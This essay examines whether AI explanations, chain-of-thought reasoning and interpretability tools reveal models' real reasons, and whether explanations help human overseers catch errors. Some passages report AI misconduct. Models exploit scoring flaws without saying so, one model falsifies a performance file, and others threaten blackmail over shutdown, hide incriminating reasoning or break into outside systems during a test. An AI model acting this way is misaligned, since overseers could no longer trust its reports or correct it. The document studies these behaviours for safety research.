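A scorecard suits a loan application made up of a few named facts. Suppose the applicant also sends a letter about her circumstances, and the bank gives the whole file to a language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and asks it whether to lend. The model is as opaque as any other large network, but it can give reasons in plain sentences, such as "I would refuse this loan because her debts are high and she missed two payments last year." If such explanations were reliable, the bank would need neither an attribution method nor a readable model.

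People can get reasons for a language model's answer in three ways. They can ask for an explanation afterward. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer. Researchers can also inspect the activity inside the network.

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, one word or part of a word at a time. The network uses all the text so far to score every possible next word, and the software picks a likely one. When the bank asks why the model recommended refusal, that text contains the application, the recommendation and the question. The network can reuse some of its internal activity from earlier in the text, so a true report is possible. But it can also produce a convincing reason from what people usually write about refused loans, and ordinary training does little to make the true report more likely.

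A chain of thought is more likely to contain the real reasons, because the model writes it first and the text then becomes part of the input for the answer. If the model writes that the applicant's debts are 45 per cent of her income, that sentence can affect what it recommends. But the application is still part of the input too, so her name or postcode could influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

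### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons leave out something that mattered by putting it there themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention it. The model's score is

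share of hints mentioned = changed answers with the hint mentioned / all answers changed to the hinted option

If the hint changes 300 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 75 of those cases, the score is 25 per cent. The other 700 questions don't count, since the hint may have had no effect on them.

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always A, then asked a new question with a different right answer and had the models reason step by step before answering. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

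The model's reasoning changed to fit its answer. One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without the pattern of A answers, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that the phrase refers to the 18-yard box, so the sentence is plausible. With the pattern, it wrote that the phrase probably belongs to American football or golf, and answered "implausible". Someone who read only the second explanation might have noticed a mistake about football, but would have had no reason to suspect that the order of the options had affected the answer.

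Turpin and colleagues also tested social bias. They wrote ambiguous stories about two people, with a weak piece of evidence against each, and asked models which one had done something wrong. Then they swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence would have swapped its answer too. The models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, and each time cited whichever piece of evidence pointed to that person. This result is the most troubling for the tradeoff claim because each explanation looks fair on its own. An auditor can find the bias only by comparing answers to matched cases, a method that critics of explanation would use anyway.

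### Models trained to reason

Companies have since trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern in the examples and an answer hidden in the question's data file. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, averaged over all six kinds. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39 per cent of the time. An overseer would particularly want to know about one of the hints, which stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned it in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent.

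Anthropic also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring gave a high score to a wrong answer. The models learned to pick that answer almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned the flaw in less than 2 per cent of their reasoning texts. In some texts they instead argued at length that the wrong answer was right.

Reasoning models may still be an improvement on earlier ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned planted cues significantly more often, though it warns that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. The measured rates also depended partly on the AI model that judged whether each text mentioned the cue. Changing that judge's instructions moved every model's rate up or down, but reasoning models still mentioned the cues more often.

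*Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer reasoning models that anyone can download and found that they mentioned hints much more often in their reasoning than in the answers that followed. Several models' answers left the hints out almost entirely. The comparison relied on a keyword search, so it indicates only the direction and rough size of the gap, and answers may omit hints partly because they are shorter. But many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning, so a refused applicant may get a less complete account than the bank's auditor, who can read the full text.

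When a language model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, its explanation can be false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had demonstrably shaped the answer.

Faithfulness does not automatically improve with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that this model has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, so outsiders have trouble following such changes. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.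 Mayne and colleagues, an outside group, have run the same evaluation on 18 leading models, which shows that a common test is feasible.

### False or merely incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any verbal account of a network must leave things out. Suppose the bank's file contains a note that a colleague would refuse the loan, and the model writes that the applicant's debts are too high without mentioning the note. If lower debts would have led to approval, the stated reason is true. The note could have worked partly through that reason, by making the model weigh the debts more heavily.

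The objection is sound, so a score of 25 per cent doesn't mean that three quarters of a model's explanations are false. An applicant who wants to lower her debts can still use the incomplete explanation, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for undue influence, because it omits the note he needs to find. The paper's evidence also depends on an AI judge whose accuracy was weak.

Another kind of test changes the reasoning text itself. Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same however the text is changed, the text did not produce it. On some tasks the answer often changed, and on others it hardly ever did. The bank could run this test without suspecting any particular hidden influence. But if the recommendation did not change, the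 bank would learn only that the reasoning had not produced it, and would still not know what had.

Like the tests of saliency maps described earlier, hint tests are limited because the tester already knows what to look for. A model could mention every planted hint and still omit other influences on its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* notes that many factors besides the single cue in its tests may affect a model's reasoning, and calls for more realistic settings, such as decisions about housing or medicine.

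### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's account with its behaviour, but researchers can also compare that account with the calculation inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it adds two numbers.

When the model worked out 36 + 59, it ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out the last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together, these results were enough to determine the answer. For example, if the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95.

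The researchers then asked the model how it had got the sum. Its answer described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5, but the network had not used that method. It had presumably learned to describe addition from the many texts that explain it, and to add by whatever method training produced.

The model's account is still a good justification, because anyone can follow the schoolbook method and confirm that the answer is 95. The false explanation does no harm here, but it would mislead someone who used it to predict the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas a network whose estimate of the answer's size is slightly off might get 105. When nobody can check the answer independently, as with the bank's recommendation, people can't tell from a sensible argument whether the answer is right or how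 the model reached it.

### Reading the network's activity

Inspecting a language model starts with the problem that most of its internal units have no clear meaning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explains why in a 2025 essay. As Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, describes it, a few units respond to one recognisable thing, but most respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers untangle the mixture by training a second, simpler network to rewrite the activity as a sum of patterns:

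activity ≈ a₁ × pattern₁ + a₂ × pattern₂ + a₃ × pattern₃ + …

There are very many patterns, but nearly all of them are inactive at any moment. The researchers, or another AI model, then label each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. These patterns, called features, can be quite subtle. One responds to hesitation, whether literal or figurative.

Features that activate one another form a circuit. When the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, which together with the "capital" feature activates the Austin feature. Researchers check what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it. After Anthropic strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

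Researchers can so far interpret only a small part of what a model does. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the share found would be 3 per cent or less. Anthropic said in 2025 that its circuit tracing captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that some of what it showed might come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, which is too slow for overseeing a system while it is running.

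### Words the model could have written

A newer method gives faster results. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal patterns that make a model more likely to write a particular word, now or later in the text. For each of the network's layers, the researchers measured how a small change in that layer's activity would change what the model goes on to write, and averaged the results over a thousand varied texts. The average removes effects that are peculiar to one text and leaves the general tendency to bring up a word. Apart from two rescaling steps, the calculation is

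word scores = W × J × h

where h is the layer's activity at one point in the text, J is the average effect of that layer on the last one, and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. The output is a ranked list of words, which a person can read in a few seconds.

Words near the top of the list need not appear anywhere in the text. When the model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears on the list before the model answers 8. To test whether the pattern for "spider" affects the answer, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the model answered 6. This test is like changing an input and running the model again, except that the change is made inside the model. It provides much stronger evidence than a match between a list and an answer.

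Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes using the method to look for reasons that models did not state. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of improving the system. "Realistic" appeared on the list as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" was on the list while it typed the false figures. Anthropic takes "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended the figures to look plausible. That is a reasonable guess, but a person had to make it because a single word doesn't show what role it plays.

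Another result bears on the argument that proven reliability can replace explanation. In an Anthropic test, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some earlier models had threatened to blackmail him, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. However, the word list contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for such words and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the good behaviour may have depended partly on the model having recognised a test. The original test results alone would not have revealed this possibility. Suppressing the patterns could also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the experiment doesn't settle how it would behave in a real office.

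In the same experiment, "leverage" and "blackmail" were on the list for Sonnet 4.5 while it read the emails, but it went on to behave well in the unaltered test. A reader who took "blackmail" as a sign of what the model was about to do would have raised a false alarm.

The method also covers only part of what happens in the network. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads amount to a few dozen concepts at a time and less than a tenth of the internal activity. When researchers removed these patterns, the model could barely reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In one experiment, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still continued it in Spanish when asked to. So the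 list can show what a model would report about a text without showing what drives its more routine behaviour. This matters for the bank because sorting thousands of similar applications may be closer to routine classification than to reasoning in steps.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that the model can write as a single unit of text, and its output for roughly the first third of the model's layers is mostly noise. The strongest results come from Anthropic's study of its own models, but the company has published the code, and *J-Space*, an explainer from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

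### Amodei and Nanda on what inspection can promise

Amodei thinks people need such methods because other evidence about an AI system's intentions is weak. He argues that asking a model whether it deceives its users cannot rule out deception, just as asking someone whether he is a terrorist cannot rule out that he is one. The model's behaviour is not a reliable guide either, since a deceptive model would hide the problem. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that is highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. In 2025 he bet strongly that this would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic set itself the goal of reliably detecting most problems with its models by 2027. He also called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work. This is close to the strict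 form of the oversight claim, though he opposed a law requiring such scans because the methods were too immature for anyone to know what to require.

Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that the methods miss too much and make too many errors to show that a model is free of deception. A suspicious pattern is evidence of a problem, but failing to find one may only mean that the tools missed it. He doesn't think behavioural testing is reliable enough either, and recommends using inspection as one safeguard among several.

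Some invented numbers show how much an unreliable scan could still be worth. Suppose 10 per cent of models of some kind are deceptive, and a scan flags 80 per cent of the deceptive ones and 5 per cent of the rest. Then

probability of deception after a clean scan = (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

The scan cuts the risk from one in ten to about one in forty-four, a large improvement, but people would want far more assurance before giving a model control of a power grid. Also, 36 per cent of its alarms are false. Nobody knows whether the 80 per cent figure is right, because researchers have no collection of models that became deceptive by themselves. They practise instead on models that colleagues have trained to misbehave. In one exercise that Amodei describes, several teams had to find a flaw that another team had planted, and several succeeded, some of them with the help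 of these tools. Anthropic also found "fraud" and "secretly" on the word list of a model trained to sabotage code. Amodei finds these results encouraging, but flaws that arise by accident may leave different traces.

The two have since moved somewhat closer. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team announced that it was shifting its aim from fully reverse-engineering models to finding methods that solve specific, measurable problems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei presents inspection as one defence alongside better training, monitoring and legislation. They still disagree about how dependable inspection can become. The method used by Gurnee and colleagues found things that no output contained, which supports Amodei, but it leaves more than nine tenths of the internal activity unread, which supports Nanda.

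### Why hundreds of agents joined in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems while taking a test of hacking skills. Nobody had foreseen this, so people had to work out the agents' reasons afterwards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI, where they had access to about 1,300 records containing the agents' full chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's scoring program worked, and less by stealing the answers.

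The conclusion rests largely on the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Among their reasons, 97 cited information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 cited task solutions or other agents' records. Since most agents gave several reasons, the investigators also had each agent's main reason classified. The main reason was the scoring program for around 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent.

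METR acknowledges how uncertain this is. The investigators thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scoring. Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had other AI agents read and classify them, and had no time to check the classifications in detail. These AI readers made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

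Even a perfect classification would show only what the agents wrote about their motives. Hint tests suggest that such text can leave out an influence that changed the outcome. The investigators could not run a comparable test here because they could not query the research model behind most of the agents. With access, they could have given some agents the scoring program's code from the start and seen whether those agents still joined in. Records of what the agents searched for are a partial check, but METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and were just looking for something useful.

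## Whether explanations help people catch errors

If the oversight claim is right, people who receive explanations should correct a system's mistakes more often than people who see only its outputs. Researchers have tested this many times, and explanations have usually not made people better at noticing when a system is wrong.

### Two ways to rely on a system badly

An overseer relies on a system appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. After the flood, the bank's overseer over-relies on the lending model if she accepts refusals caused by skipped payments. She under-relies on it if she distrusts it so much that she also approves applicants who have lost their income and can't repay.

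Let q be the share of outputs that are right, f the share of right outputs that people follow, and o the share of wrong outputs that they override. Then

appropriate reliance = q × f + (1 − q) × o

This score can be high even when oversight fails completely. If a system is right 90 per cent of the time, someone who accepts everything scores 90 per cent and catches no errors. The oversight claim is mainly about o, although a higher o is of little use if people achieve it by rejecting correct outputs too.

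In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) have people judge a case alone, then see the system's advice and decide whether to change their answer. They measure reliance by how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and by how often people keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong. In the experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Buijsman reports that the system was right 86 per cent of the time, but the control group was right 55.5 per cent of the time without its advice and 53.9 per cent with it. He attributes this to under-reliance, because people in that group kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements.

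Participants' reluctance to switch to the system's answer can't alone explain why their accuracy fell. If they had switched in a random 28 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 points. Either they tended to switch when their first answer was right, or the system's accuracy was well below 86 per cent on the reviews they saw.

An experiment can test whether explanations help people catch a system's errors only if the system makes some. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct. Such an experiment can show that explanations help people accept correct advice, but not that they help people notice when the advice is wrong.

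Participants must also be able to get some cases right that the system gets wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier studies in which explanations seemed to help. In one, people spotted fake reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI. Finally, the comparison group must see the system's answer without the explanation, or researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the answer.

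### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

The experiments closest to the oversight claim test whether people notice a model's large mistakes on unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four of them with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. The two-fact formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

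The formula doesn't factor in whether an apartment's layout makes sense. It values a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. Everyone could see the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, so they all had the information needed to question that price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the short formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than the others did, even though following it would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw none. A repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave the same results.

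In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. The message improved people's estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the formula made no significant difference.

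People given an inherently interpretable model corrected the problem no better than those given a model they couldn't read, even after a novelty warning had directed them to it. The warning itself did help. This is strong evidence against assuming that a readable model improves oversight, though the participants were not professionals and did only one kind of task.

The readable formula did help the researchers see, from the large weight on bathrooms, that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and they used this to design the test. Like the team that found the asthma rule, they had plenty of time and were looking for failures, while the participants had to judge one price after another.

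### More agreement, whether the system is right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations with 1,626 people, using AI systems about as accurate as the people they assisted. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that LIME identified as important. On the reviews, participants earned a bonus for beating the AI's accuracy, so they couldn't earn it by always following the AI.

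On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and people who also saw the highlighted words reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and law questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

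Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the law questions, one of the researchers used a preparation book to write a plausible argument for every option, so even wrong recommendations came with a well-written case. The team also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. This made people less likely to agree with those recommendations, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

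Recent work with language models has found much the same. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources let people check an answer without trusting the model's argument, and inconsistencies show that the argument is flawed.

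*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why an improvement in the overall score can be misleading. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a small difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the reported margin of error, the true figure with explanations is probably between about 32 and 44 per cent, so a large gain in catching errors is unlikely.

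The overall score can rise in this way because most of a system's advice is usually right. Suppose it is right in 80 per cent of cases and explanations raise the share of right advice that people follow from 80 to 84 per cent. With the measured figures for wrong advice, the score changes from

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.400 = 0.720

to

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.377 ≈ 0.747

The people in this example rely on the system more appropriately overall, but they catch slightly fewer of its errors. That is an improvement for a company that wants employees to accept good advice, but not for someone responsible for catching failures.

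In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations more often, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. The correlation between reliance and use of explanations was weak, at 0.26, and may only mean that trusting people read explanations and sceptical people look for evidence.

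There is less good evidence about professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated fewer than a sixth of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map, about seven more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant. Language models can give doctors reasons in ordinary prose, but according to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, earlier studies of physicians who used them mostly measured diagnostic accuracy and neglected how the explanations influenced the physicians.

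The older evidence as a whole was no more favourable. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions people made with and without explanations. Simpler information may help more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that telling people how accurate the AI was did more to help them decide when to follow it than showing them heatmaps of important words. But people don't use accuracy figures very well either. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman describes, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate.

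### Paths through a maze

Explanations have helped in some experiments. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking an answer is worth the effort, and that explanations often fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who must read a whole review to see whether the words an AI highlighted are misleading could judge the review herself.

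The team tested this with 731 people and mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could see the mistake by following it. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily. In the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy.

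The same path written as directions, such as "left, up, right", brought no such benefit. It contained the same information, but people had to trace each step themselves. In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. The group was very small, and the result is weak evidence about oversight because a program that can detect when a path crosses a wall can reject the answer by itself.

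Rewards mattered too. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, g the gain from correcting it and c the cost of checking. If checking always reveals the right answer, it pays when

p × g > c

Participants could earn either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Someone who expects one in five of the AI's answers to be wrong gains an average of 0.2 cents per maze by checking at the lower reward and 10 cents at the higher one. People over-relied on the AI less when the reward was higher. An explanation makes checking easier, but an employer who rewards staff for the number of cases they process makes it harder for them to spend time checking, as Robodebt's targets did.

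The formula also suggests why a better system can lead to worse decisions. Buijsman describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate spent less time, clicked less and did worse overall than those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate. When errors fall from 25 to 15 per cent, the expected gain from checking an answer falls by 40 per cent, so reduced effort is understandable, but here it harmed decisions more than the better AI improved them. The recruiters' effort fell within a single experiment, without the years of watching that eroded the skills of Bainbridge's operators.

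Something similar may have happened in a 2023 study of 758 consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On business problems where the model lacked some context, consultants who used it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of consultants without it. Brief training in using the model increased the drop to 29 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for untrained users. Buijsman thinks the consultants probably copied its answers with less independent thought. Neither study tested explanations, so they show how people come to miss errors but not whether explanations would have prevented this.

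Other designs use cognitive forcing, which means they make people think before accepting a system's answer. De Jong and colleagues (2025) did this by giving people partial explanations, and Buijsman reports that this reduced over-reliance and improved performance. An earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss used several methods, including making people wait before they saw an explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the 2025 result is more encouraging.

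Spatola (2024) tested what happens when a system gets worse during use, which is closer to an unforeseen situation. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. According to Buijsman, those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more. When its accuracy fell, people did not reduce their reliance, and those who had relied on it most did worst. Explanations seem to have protected people by making them rely on the chatbot less from the start, rather than by helping them notice that it had changed. In most of the other experiments, explanations instead raised agreement, and the effort of checking doesn't obviously account for the difference.

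With that exception, explanations have helped mainly when a wrong answer came with a visibly flawed explanation, and when people could spot the flaw more easily than they could do the task. A path through a wall meets both conditions. The highlighted words in a review usually do not, because a negative review can contain enthusiastic sentences. The results for book reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. Explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, and most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy.

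Everyone knows beforehand that a path through a maze must not cross a wall, but unforeseen situations often lack such a rule. If a bank explains a refusal by citing three missed payments, the reason looks good to anyone who has not heard about the payment holiday. The bank's overseer, who has heard of it, can spot the mistake in seconds. The explanation therefore helps only if she already knows the relevant fact and remembers to apply it, and the apartment experiments show that people can overlook a relevant fact even when it is on the screen.

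### Whether anyone has tested understanding

The simplest reading of the disappointing results is that explanations don't help people oversee systems. Buijsman thinks instead that current methods give people no understanding, so the experiments have not tested whether understanding helps. He points to studies in which people who saw explanations were no better at predicting a system's output for new cases. On most philosophical accounts, someone who grasps an explanation of a thing should be better at predicting it. If participants learned nothing about the system, it is unsurprising that they didn't catch more of its errors.

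Doubts about whether explanations are faithful to the model support him. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that an explanation can misdescribe the model even when the model's prediction is right. A false explanation can't give anyone a true understanding. The simulated AI in the mazes had no internal reasoning behind its paths for an explanation to describe. A real model answered the law questions, but a researcher wrote the arguments for its answers without drawing on its calculations.

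But Buijsman's reading must be open to disproof, or he could dismiss every failed explanation as one that people had not understood. An experiment could first measure whether an explanation helps people predict what the system will do, including on unusual cases. It could then test whether people who predict the system better also override more of its mistakes, when they know enough to recognise them. If they did not, and the result held for several tasks and for professionals, the simple reading would be better.

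The apartment experiments come close to this test, and their results go against Buijsman. The formula was the model itself, so it was a faithful explanation. People who saw the short version predicted the model's prices better than anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this may even have hurt them on the three-bathroom apartment, because someone who correctly predicts an inflated price may then start her own estimate from it. People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and their lower guesses of its price may have led them to more sensible estimates of their own.

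Participants also had the knowledge they needed, since people without a model gave lower prices for the unusual apartments than people with one. So Buijsman can't say that these participants had no idea what such an apartment was worth or, by his own measure, that they failed to understand the model. He could reply that predicting a price shows only limited understanding, and that an expert who knew why the model valued bathrooms so highly would have seen the problem. That may be true, but it would take a study of experts to show it.

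The highlighted paths did help, so the simple reading also goes too far. But they helped people check an answer, and people learned nothing from them about why the AI had chosen it. In this respect the paths are more like a justification than an explanation, as is the language model's schoolbook account of its addition. The result is encouraging for people who design tools for checking outputs, but it gives less support to the oversight claim, which concerns the system's actual reasons.

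Overconfidence can also make explanations less useful. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), explanations had no significant effect on the performance or reliance of participants who overestimated their own ability. People who are sure of their own answer have little reason to study the system's, so better explanations might not help them.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

A law that requires people to look for a system's errors may do harm if they often can't find them. Ben Green warned in 2022 that such a law can make a flawed system seem legitimate. Suppose a welfare office wants to use a system that wrongly refuses many claims. The office can answer objections by pointing to the official who approves every refusal. If the official rarely notices a mistake, claimants are hardly better off, but the office faces less opposition and has an employee to blame.

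Explanations could make this worse. An official who signs a refusal with a list of reasons attached appears to have made an informed decision. The experiments suggest that the list may also make the official more likely to approve a wrong refusal.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail in this way. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They conclude that organisations should design oversight better, by deliberately assigning it to trained people who have enough time and by sharing it among several groups. A compliance officer, for example, could order retraining based on patients' reports. They define effective oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm.

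By that standard, an official who prevents no harm is not an effective overseer, even if the rules designate him as one. But this answers Green only if somebody measures the results. The welfare office could add claims with known errors to the official's caseload, just as screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images. It could then publish how many of the errors he catches and how many correct decisions he overturns.

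Even a weak check can be worth keeping, provided it introduces fewer errors than it removes. An official who catches 40 per cent of wrongful refusals, about the rate at which people overrode wrong advice in the 2026 experiment, spares 40 of every 100 wrongly refused claimants an appeal. But the other 60 still go without their money, so having the official there doesn't justify adopting a system that would be unacceptable without him. Green's objection applies when an office treats the official's presence as proof that the system is safe.
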